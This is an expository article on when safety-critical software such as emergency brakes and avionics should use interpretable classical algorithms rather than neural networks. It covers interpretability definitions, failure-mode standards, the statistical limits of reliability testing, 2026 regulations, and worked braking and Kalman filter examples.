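# Interpretable classical algorithms instead of deep learning where failures must be explained

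## What counts as an interpretable algorithm and a failure mode

Safety-relevant software is software whose errors can injure people or damage property, such as the code that brakes a car or holds an aircraft on course. Engineers can write out the steps themselves, from physics, geometry, statistics or logic, or fit a model to data and keep it small enough for a trained person to read. They can also train a deep neural network, a model with millions or billions of numerical parameters, which a training program adjusts until the errors on example data are small. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues generally favour simpler models but acknowledge that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text. Some engineers still prefer a simpler method for a safety function, because they can predict how it will fail and find out afterwards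 why it did.

### One brake, built two ways

A hypothetical automatic emergency brake shows the difference. In one version, a radar measures the distance to the obstacle ahead, and the program brakes when that distance falls below a limit computed from the car's speed and the deceleration the tyres can deliver. An engineer can predict how this brake will fail without having seen it fail. On ice, the tyres deliver less deceleration than the formula assumes, so the brake acts too late. A radar echo from a steel bridge joint triggers it unnecessarily. Snow on the sensor leaves the program without a distance measurement. After a crash, the engineer can read the measured distance, the speed and the computed limit from the recorder. The repair depends on whether the distance was wrong, the limit was too short, or the hydraulics did not respond to a command sent in time.

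In the other version, a neural network takes camera images and outputs "brake" or "do not brake". Before release, the engineer can report how often it erred on test images, broken down by rain, darkness or type of obstacle. These figures don't cover situations nobody tested, and a committee of the US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), considers it impossible to inspect the internals of a large network for gaps in coverage.

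After a crash, running the network again on the recorded images will normally give the same wrong output, along with every intermediate number. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, think "black box" is not quite the right name because researchers can inspect all the arithmetic. The difficulty is connecting millions of values to concepts people care about. An engineer can therefore reproduce the failure and still be unable to explain it. Rudin and colleagues consider this a problem even for very reliable self-driving cars.

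The radar version is clearer partly because its task is easier, since it does not have to recognise anything. If a neural network supplies the distance, the formula is still readable, but it depends on a measurement that is not. An investigator who finds that the distance was wrong must then work out why the network produced it.

### Written procedures and learned models

Two kinds of software count as readable. One is the classical algorithm, a procedure whose steps engineers wrote from physics, geometry, statistics or logic, such as a filter, a control law or a search. Rudner and Toner's example is a simplified aircraft autopilot that lifts the nose if it drops and rolls a little right if the plane banks left. Real autopilots have more complicated rules, but people can still see afterwards which condition triggered which action.

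An interpretable model is learned from data, and a trained person can read and check its full calculation. Rudner and Toner's example is a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It multiplies each input by a number learned from data and adds the results. Anyone can read the two numbers.

Rudin and colleagues define interpretable machine learning by the constraints that developers put on the model. In simplified form, training looks for the model *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

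average loss(*f*) + C × interpretability penalty(*f*)

The loss measures the errors on the training data. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, for instance with every extra rule, and the constant C sets how much error the developer will accept for a simpler model. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the penalty is the number of leaves in a decision tree (end points that each hold one answer), and C is 0.01. An extra leaf is then worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. Developers can also impose hard limits, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as a given input rises.

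A black-box model is one whose calculation is too large or complicated for a person to follow, such as a deep neural network or a large ensemble of trees. Rudin and colleagues also use the term for proprietary formulas, but secrecy is a different problem from complexity because the owner can end it by publishing the formula.

Failures in the two readable families have different sources. A person chose every constant in a control law, and an investigator can ask why. An investigator can also read a learned weight to see what relation the model uses, but no one chose that weight, so the reason for the relation has to be found in the data.

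### Three senses of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas, and he divided model transparency into three properties.

A model is **simulatable** if a person can work through every calculation from its input and parameters in reasonable time. A three-line rule list and a shallow decision tree are both simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares such models, caps the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

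A tree with 5,000 leaves does not have it. Such a tree, if every split is a yes-or-no question, contains 4,999 splits, and nobody can hold those in mind and say what the tree will do across all inputs. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules. A single decision is another story: if the tree is balanced, any one input passes only 12 or 13 splits, which a person can trace in a minute or two. Lipton allows for this by suggesting that simulatability may have two subtypes, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work behind a single prediction. For safety work the split matters a good deal. The large tree still lets an investigator trace one bad output after an accident, but it does not let a reviewer foresee the bad outputs by reading. (A program could check all 5,000 leaves against a stated rule, so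 the reviewer is not helpless.)

**Decomposability** means that a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation on its own. The usual example is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, so each input's contribution can be plotted and read. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes much of the readability of GAMs to the absence of interactions between inputs. Lipton cautions that the inputs themselves must be understandable, which rules out models built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. Lipton also warns that a readable part can still mislead. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

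**Algorithmic transparency** means that a person understands the procedure, even if they couldn't carry it out by hand. Lipton applied the term to the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks when he wrote. The later *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies the term to the procedure that produces the output. Its example is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which in its simplest form finds the stored case most similar to the new one and assigns the same class.

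Only the later reading applies to a classical algorithm, because it has no training step. For example, no one could work by hand through a program that searches a million road segments for the shortest route, but an engineer can prove that it returns the shortest route whenever the map is correct. The program has algorithmic transparency without simulatability, which is probably enough for many safety functions.

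Lipton holds that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, so choosing one of these families does not guarantee an interpretable model. In his view, a long rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Failure modes, causes and hazards

Safety engineers have separate words for the parts of a failure. Much of the vocabulary for cars comes from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that create danger even though nothing in them is broken. The table shows how the terms apply to the radar brake.

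| Term | Meaning | On the radar brake |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A particular way in which a function can go wrong | The brake acts too late |
| Cause | Whatever brings the failure mode about | Any of the last three rows |
| Effect | What follows from the failure mode | The car reaches the obstacle still moving |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A car closing on an obstacle with too little braking |
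| Random hardware fault | A part breaks at an unpredictable moment | A joint in the speed sensor cracks, and the sensor reads low |
| Systematic fault | A mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance | The code treats miles per hour as kilometres per hour |
| Functional insufficiency | Nothing is broken, but the method is inadequate for the situation | The formula contains a dry-road deceleration, and the road is icy |

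The cracked joint, the unit error and the ice all produce the same failure mode but need very different remedies. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's restatement of the standard, random hardware failures follow a probability distribution, and engineers can predict their rate with reasonable accuracy. A second speed sensor therefore helps against the cracked joint, but a second copy of the program does not help against the unit error, because both copies make the same mistake at the same moment. Only a change to the design or the production process removes a systematic fault such as the unit error. All software faults are systematic, because software does not wear out.

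If a car's brakes do exactly what their designers intended but the car still hits another on black ice, the failure falls under ISO 21448. That standard covers insufficiencies in the specification and in how the parts perform. ISO's 2021 draft adds the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Under the draft, one could regard a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, but the categories remain separate because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it, and the black-ice crash involves no such deviation.

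ISO 21448 applies especially to emergency intervention systems that depend on complex sensors and processing, whether or not they use machine learning, so readable software is not generally exempt. The standard excludes functions, such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers have well-established and well-trusted methods of design and testing.

Functional insufficiency covers a very large share of what can go wrong in a neural network. The National Academies committee explains that the data specify what a learned component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. Such a system can fail even when its code and hardware are sound. An engineer can trace the radar brake's insufficiency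 to one constant in one formula, but the bear classifier's insufficiency lay in photographs missing from its training data.

Engineers record failure modes with methods such as FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), fault trees and STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). They then use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operating conditions, which are the situations the software is intended for. A brake whose operating conditions exclude ice also needs a monitor, which is a check that runs alongside the main function, and a fallback, which is a simpler safe behaviour the system switches to, such as a lower top speed near freezing.

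### Explaining a black box after training

Developers who want both a neural network's accuracy and reasons for its decisions often use post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces for a black-box model's outputs after training. That method may fit a small model that imitates the large one, or draw a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output.

The best-known criticism of this practice is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be a readable model that does the same job, and the developer could discard the black box. A developer who still needs the black box must therefore have an explanation that differs from it on some inputs. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the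 explanation is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust any single explanation.

Even a model that matches the network's outputs may not explain them, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that race mattered in that model and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used it. Similarly, in an accident investigation, an imitation of the network might reproduce the crash but point to the wrong cause. Saliency maps have another weakness, which Rudin shows with two maps for one photograph. One gives the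 evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same.

Rudin also claims that switching to an interpretable model on structured data usually reduces accuracy little or not at all, but the argument about explanations does not depend on that claim.

Lipton had already given the main reply, which is that a post-hoc account may be useful to a model's users even if it fails to show how the model works. Rudner and Toner are otherwise sceptical of saliency maps, but they give an example in which the maps show that an image classifier identified a sailboat partly from the ocean around it. An engineer who sees this can test whether the classifier misses sailboats pictured on trailers. Because the map only has to suggest the test, it can be incomplete or sometimes wrong without invalidating the result.

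Rudin's dilemma seems sound against any explanation offered as a stand-in for the whole model. It has much less force against a narrower account, such as "covering the ocean lowers the score for sailboat", which accurately reports one experiment. Rudin comes close to granting this when she proposes renaming many explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". How much unfaithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. A false lead during testing wastes a few hours, but a false cause identified after a crash can lead engineers to repair the wrong part and leave the real fault in vehicles still in use.

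### The National Academies report of 2025

The National Academies committee studied machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, as of the end of 2024. It found that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards. Their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well across their operating conditions. The committee compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common requirement of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and counts single images, while engineers usually state failure rates per hour of operation. Still, no plausible conversion closes the gap, and the committee judges that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge it.

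The committee reports that machine learning matches or exceeds people at many tasks and calls it indispensable in the car industry. It advises engineers to build systems that meet the required failure rate even though the learned component does not, for example by adding fault detection, or radar and lidar (laser ranging) for cases where camera-based recognition fails. It does not tell them to return to classical algorithms. It also wants researchers to give learned components several qualities they lack, including traceability, which it describes as the ability to trace an output error to the relevant training data or to a breach of the operating conditions.

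## Deciding whether failures must be explained

An engineer who rejects a neural network because nobody could explain its failures may give up accuracy that would have prevented some of them. Many functions don't need explanations for their failures, so a team should decide whether it needs them before comparing methods. That depends on how bad a failure would be, whether anyone could prevent or undo the harm, how often failures would occur, and who would want the explanation.

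### Severity, control and frequency

Car makers already answer some of these questions in writing. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. These ratings combine into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The standard doesn't rate reversibility separately, although it matters for explanations. If software suggests a poor cruising altitude, the aircraft burns extra fuel until somebody notices, but a death can't be reversed, and explaining it can at most help prevent another.

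A person is a safeguard only if they have the time, information and authority to act. The National Academies committee notes that machine learning is now common in medical imaging, where the software advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. It considers this arrangement inconsistent with many safety-critical systems, whose makers should demonstrate safety before deployment and without relying on human intervention. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), adds that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

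If a failure is common and harmless, a team can count thousands of cases and measure whether a new version does better, without understanding any of them. If it is rare and deadly, the team may have only one case to learn from, and it must then show that its repair worked. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount. From failure records alone, a team can gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time without a failure. An engineer who knows the cause can at least check directly that the repair removes it.

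### What each person needs to know

Suppose the emergency brake stops a car for no good reason and the car behind runs into it. Several people will want an explanation, but they need different things from it.

| Person | What they need to know | Is a post-hoc explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which reading, constant or training data caused the braking, and where else it would happen | As a lead to test, but not as proof that a repair works |
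| Operator (here, the driver) | Whether to rely on the brake today, and in what conditions to switch it off | Often, if it predicts the brake's behaviour correctly |
| Investigator | The sequence of events that really led to the crash | No |
| Regulator | Whether the maker dealt with this hazard before release, and whether the rest of the fleet is safe | Not on its own |
| Injured person | What caused the injury, and who is responsible | Not if it might name the wrong cause |

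Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, sort explanations partly by whether they come from the process that made the decision ("introspective") or not (post-hoc). They think it is vital to know which kind one has when correcting faults, predicting how critical systems will behave or holding someone accountable. For everyday user experience, such as when a service robot surprises someone, they would accept a plausible explanation and might even prefer it to a true one that is harder to follow.

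That allowance seems too generous for people who operate safety equipment. A driver who thinks the brake reacts to bridge joints, when it reacts to low sun, will switch it off in the wrong places.

Sheh and Monteath also distinguish explaining how a model used its inputs from explaining how training produced the model. In their example, an image recogniser on an autonomous military machine mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map isn't enough for the machine's owners to find out what else it might mistake for a weapon. They also need to know how it learned the association. Developers and regulators usually need this fuller explanation because they are responsible for every copy of the software, including those that haven't failed yet.

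Regulators also differ in when they need failures explained. The National Academies committee notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in a safety system's development, while the US road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. A regulator that acts late has less chance to question the design, so it probably depends more on reconstructing accidents. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before a system enters broad use instead.

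### What failure-free testing can establish

Most of these people would have little to explain if testing could show that failures practically never happen. Testing can do this for moderate failure-rate targets but not for the strictest ones, as a simple calculation confirms.

Assume that the software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability of getting through n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

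e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/1,000 per hour, so the test does not rule out a failure every 333 hours. Dividing 3 by a target failure rate gives the failure-free test time needed to meet that target.

| Target: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running non-stop | 1,000 units running non-stop |
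|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 hours | 3 × 10^4 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10^7 hours | 3 × 10^7 | about 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^9 hours | 3 × 10^9 | about 342,000 years | 342 years |

These figures assume that the test produces no failures. A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7. If the team then fixes the fault, it has, strictly speaking, a new program and must start counting again. The test conditions must also resemble real use, since a program's reliability varies with its environment.

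The figure of 10^9 comes from civil aviation, where it is the usual limit for catastrophic failure conditions. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the target is not excessive. The limit formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify the other risks.

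Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement is ten times stricter, at one failure in 10^9 flights of ten hours each. They calculate that the average wait for a first failure is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten units on test.

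Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the observer believed before the test and updates it. For an observer with no prior opinion, after t₀ hours without failure:

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed the program had that chance before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini therefore look for evidence that could justify such a strong belief.

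### Attempts to shorten the test

Running tests faster than real time helps in a few cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could reach the aviation target in 16 days if each trial took a tenth of a second. A digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so trials of that length would not speed up its testing. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

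Another idea is to measure how reliability improves as engineers remove faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

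Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If their errors were independent, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would produce, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Voting still improves reliability, but nobody can measure the size of the improvement in the time available either.

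### Why the limit covers classical software too

The 3/n calculation does not depend on what is inside the program, so it applies both to the radar brake's one-line formula and to the network that reads camera images. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the difficulty to design faults in complex systems generally. They reject the suggestion that engineers should build such functions in hardware instead, because a hardware version of the same complexity may be just as hard to validate.

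Classical software can offer other kinds of evidence. A designer can keep the program simple, change as little as possible from a trusted earlier version, or prove that it has a particular property. For the radar brake, an engineer could prove that the formula's braking distance never shrinks as speed rises. That proof would cover every speed, including untested ones. Butler and Finelli conclude that for the most demanding applications, the choice between voting versions and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) must rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". People can reason this way only about a design they understand, and this is the best statistical argument for a readable design.

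A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If a proof about braking distance assumes a dry road, the car may still fail to stop in time on ice. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that yet qualified. In 2011 they found their basic message still valid. They complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and insisted that good development practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable product.

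In their view, the limit on what engineers can establish depends on the system. A nuclear protection system, for example, might in principle need only a few lines of code. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory is more hopeful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

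*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the standard's strictest safety level, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What the rules required in late 2026

None of the main rules requires interpretable models. The binding ones all require evidence that the system performs as intended, but their other requirements differ.

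| Rule | Interpretable model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | In effect, at levels A to C | A trace from each requirement to the code |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | No | Yes, to suit the person and the risk |
| FAA, case by case | No | Human understanding or human oversight |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | No, in draft | Not yet settled |
| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | No | A reasoned safety argument, not an explanation of each output |
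| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI in functional safety) | No | No, because it contains no requirements |
| Medical device rules | No | Mostly no |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes, enough for users to interpret the output |

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, comes closest to requiring a readable design. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At levels A to C, developers must be able to trace requirements to source code and back. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, which compares American and European practice, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation. For example, a reviewer can check that a line of code carries out the requirement to warn below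 500 feet, but cannot identify the weights that do so in a network.

EASA's guidance gives developers more freedom. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer may choose a more interpretable architecture or add post-hoc methods such as heat maps. The guidance distinguishes explanations for engineers and auditors from those for pilots and controllers, and it covers data recording for accident investigation. If full insight into the model isn't achievable, EASA expects extra safety measures. At first, it will consider only models trained offline on labelled examples, and it will accept no learned components at levels A or B, the most critical functions, however well the developer explains them.

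Much of this guidance was still provisional in September 2026, when EASA described it to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. The agency published the second issue in March 2024 and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a further proposal in 2026 would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. EASA wants the level of explanation to be "fit for the safety and operational context", which leaves much to judgement.

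The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap starts with low-criticality functions and models that stop learning before they enter service. Applicants must show that people can trace the system's decisions to requirements and can understand or oversee those decisions. This wording seems to allow oversight without understanding. The roadmap relies on existing safety processes wherever they work, though the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

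SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The draft covers models up to level C that learn from labelled examples and don't adapt in service. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

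For cars, ISO 26262 requires developers to specify safety requirements, trace them through the design and test against them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and the standard on functional insufficiencies to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. Developers must argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable. An explanation of the model can support that argument, but so can test results and monitoring.

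ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also published ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into what existing safety standards can cover, what they can cover with additional methods, and what they have no known way to cover. As a technical report, it is only advisory. The two bodies have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

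Medical device rules focus on risk and performance. The EU regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and the software standard IEC 62304 requires makers to trace requirements to tests and risk controls. A maker can satisfy both with a neural network whose individual outputs no one can explain. US law gives some makers a reason to explain their software's outputs. Since 2016 it has exempted certain advisory software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, which is where neural networks are strongest.

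The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, human oversight and appropriate accuracy, and make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. The Act does not explicitly require this interpretation to rest on the model's real calculation, so a post-hoc explanation may be enough. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The European Commission then proposed amendments to simplify EU rules, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

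The duties for aircraft and cars come through each sector's own legislation, and EASA's proposed specifications cover aviation. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers most of the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not products such as cars, so someone hurt by a faulty emergency brake cannot use it to get an explanation.

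### A short decision procedure

A team can work through the questions in this order:

1. Describe the worst credible harm, and decide whether anyone could reverse it.
2. Check whether a person would have the time, information and authority to prevent it.
3. Set a target failure rate and divide 3 by it to get the failure-free hours required. Decide whether the team can run that test in realistic conditions, and run it again after each change.
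4. List the people who would want to know why a failure happened, and mark those who need the real cause.
5. Look up the rules for the sector and the assurance level.

If a rule requires failures to be explained, the team must be able to explain them. Otherwise, the team needs explanations if the harm is serious and irreversible, no one can reliably prevent it, and the test in step 3 isn't feasible. When these answers conflict, the team should probably rely on step 4. A team that expects an accident investigation should be able to give the investigator useful information.

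A team needs explanations for unwanted hard braking on a motorway, which may cause a fatal crash because the driver behind has perhaps a second to react. As an illustration, suppose the maker wants fewer than one such event in 10^8 hours of driving, which requires 3 × 10^8 failure-free hours of testing. A hundred test cars running day and night would take 342 years. A million customers driving an hour a day would take 300 days, but they would be exposed to the risk being measured, and a software update on day 200 would mean starting again. Investigators, the regulator and the injured also need to know the real cause. The maker must therefore be able to say why the car braked. This doesn't yet rule out a neural network for recognising obstacles, because that choice also depends on how much accuracy would be lost with an interpretable method.

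Measured performance is enough for Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Collins built it with a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. A poor suggestion would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. The team can compare the network with the older algorithm on as many simulated flights as it likes. It needs about 3,000 representative cases without a poor suggestion to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 is poor (again an illustrative target).

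Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on a way to show compliance after Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA treated the function as level D because it only suggests an altitude and a pilot always decides. If a later version let the autopilot climb to the suggested altitude by itself, the team would have to go through the questions again from the start.

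## Choosing a classical algorithm for sensor data and control

A team that must explain failures should first check whether engineers can write the function by hand. They often can when physics or geometry connects the inputs to the right output, as it does for distances, speeds and angles. Four classical methods cover much of this work: a threshold rule, a Kalman filter, random sampling and a precomputed decision table. Each works only under certain assumptions, and an engineer can often calculate on paper what will happen when an assumption fails. Numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

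### A braking threshold from physics

The radar brake's limit is a threshold rule, based on the shortest distance in which the car can stop from its speed v:

brake when distance ≤ v²/(2a) + v·t

Here a is the deceleration the brakes can deliver and t is the delay before they act. The first term is the distance the car covers while slowing from v to zero. The second is the distance it covers at speed v during the delay. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 8 m/s² and t = 0.2 s, the limit is 25 + 4 = 29 m.

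Suppose the speed sensor reads 10% low. The program then works with 18 m/s and starts braking at 20.25 + 3.6 = 23.85 m. The car is really travelling at 20 m/s, so it covers 4 m before the brakes act and has 19.85 m left. It reaches the obstacle at

√(400 − 2 × 8 × 19.85) ≈ 9.1 m/s

or about 33 km/h. If the sensor reports a fraction k of the true speed, the general result is

impact speed² = v²(1 − k²) + 2a·v·t·(1 − k)

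An engineer can therefore work out how bad this failure will be before anyone builds the car. A reading 1% low gives an impact at 2.9 m/s, and one 5% low gives 6.5 m/s. Small errors have a large effect on impact speed because a braking car loses much of its speed at the end of its stopping distance. Braking at 8 m/s², it is still doing 4 m/s one metre before it stops.

The same arithmetic works for the other assumptions. The car hits at 4 m/s if the radar reads the distance one metre too long, at 8 m/s if the brakes need 0.4 s to act, and at 12.2 m/s if a wet road allows only 5 m/s². The recorder will usually show which of these happened. Slow brakes lengthen the gap between the command and the deceleration. On the wet road, the command comes on time but the deceleration levels off at 5 m/s². A speed reading that is too low is harder to spot because the program behaves correctly for the speed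 it received, so the investigator needs a second source, such as satellite positions.

Constant deceleration is a simplification. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) divides emergency braking into four phases and allows time for the brake system to respond and for the deceleration to build up. If the system takes 0.1 s to respond and the deceleration then rises evenly for 0.2 s, the car stops in almost the same distance as if full braking had begun halfway through the rise, so t should be 0.2 s. An engineer who measured only the response time would set t to 0.1 s, and the car would start braking 2 m too late.

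Engineers can replace the fixed deceleration with one that depends on the road. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) calculates it by multiplying the road's peak friction by the acceleration of gravity, and adds a fixed safety margin to the braking distance. Braking then depends on a friction estimate, which can also be wrong. A fixed margin protects less at higher speeds. At 20 m/s, a margin of 5.15 m makes up for a speed reading that is 10% low, but at 30 m/s the margin would have to be 11.3 m. A larger margin causes more unnecessary braking.

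If the obstacle is a moving car, the rule can subtract the distance that car needs to stop. *Vision Zero* (2019) uses a more detailed version of this formula, which also limits how abruptly the braking force builds up. It argues by induction that a car that starts at a safe distance and responds as specified will never hit the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than the formula allows for. If two cars travel at 20 m/s and both can brake at 8 m/s², the stopping distances cancel and the simplified rule leaves a gap of only 4 m. If the front car then hits a lorry and stops dead, it slows down harder than the formula allows for, so the proof doesn't apply. The car behind uses up the 4 m during its own 0.2 s delay and hits the front car at full speed.

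A similar formula appears in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. The system must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the difference in speed. Multiplying by v gives the braking rule again, with a = 6 m/s² and t = 0.35 s, so the distance is 40.3 m for a speed difference of 20 m/s. This requirement applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. The regulation states that the system might not avoid every collision in other conditions.

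### A Kalman filter for noisy readings

Radar readings scatter around the true distance, and a brake that used each one directly would respond to the scatter. A Kalman filter combines the readings with a prediction of how the distance should change. It repeats three steps:

1. Predict. Take the last estimate and use a model of the motion to compute the present distance, along with a variance that describes how uncertain the prediction is.
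2. Compare. Subtract the prediction from the new reading. Engineers call this difference the innovation.
3. Correct. Move the estimate part of the way towards the reading.

The gain, the fraction in step 3, is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the sensor's variances. Suppose the filter predicts 10.0 m with a variance of 0.05, and the radar's variance is 0.04. The innovation then has a variance of 0.09, and the gain is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. A reading of 10.3 m moves the estimate to 10.17 m.

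Before correcting, the program can test whether the reading is plausible. It squares the innovation and divides by the variance. If the filter's assumptions hold and it measures one quantity, the ratio exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With a reading of 10.9 m, the ratio is

(10.9 − 10.0)² / 0.09 = 0.81 / 0.09 = 9

so the program rejects the reading and keeps the prediction. At this limit it also rejects one good reading in 20. At ten readings a second that is one every two seconds, so a single rejection is weak evidence of a broken sensor.

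*Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva, 2025) applies this test to a simulated satellite that determines its orientation with a gyroscope, a star tracker and a magnetometer. When one sensor gave a false spike lasting 0.3 s, the filter detected and ignored it, and its estimates stayed accurate. Running the test separately for each sensor also identifies the faulty one, so the filter can continue with the others.

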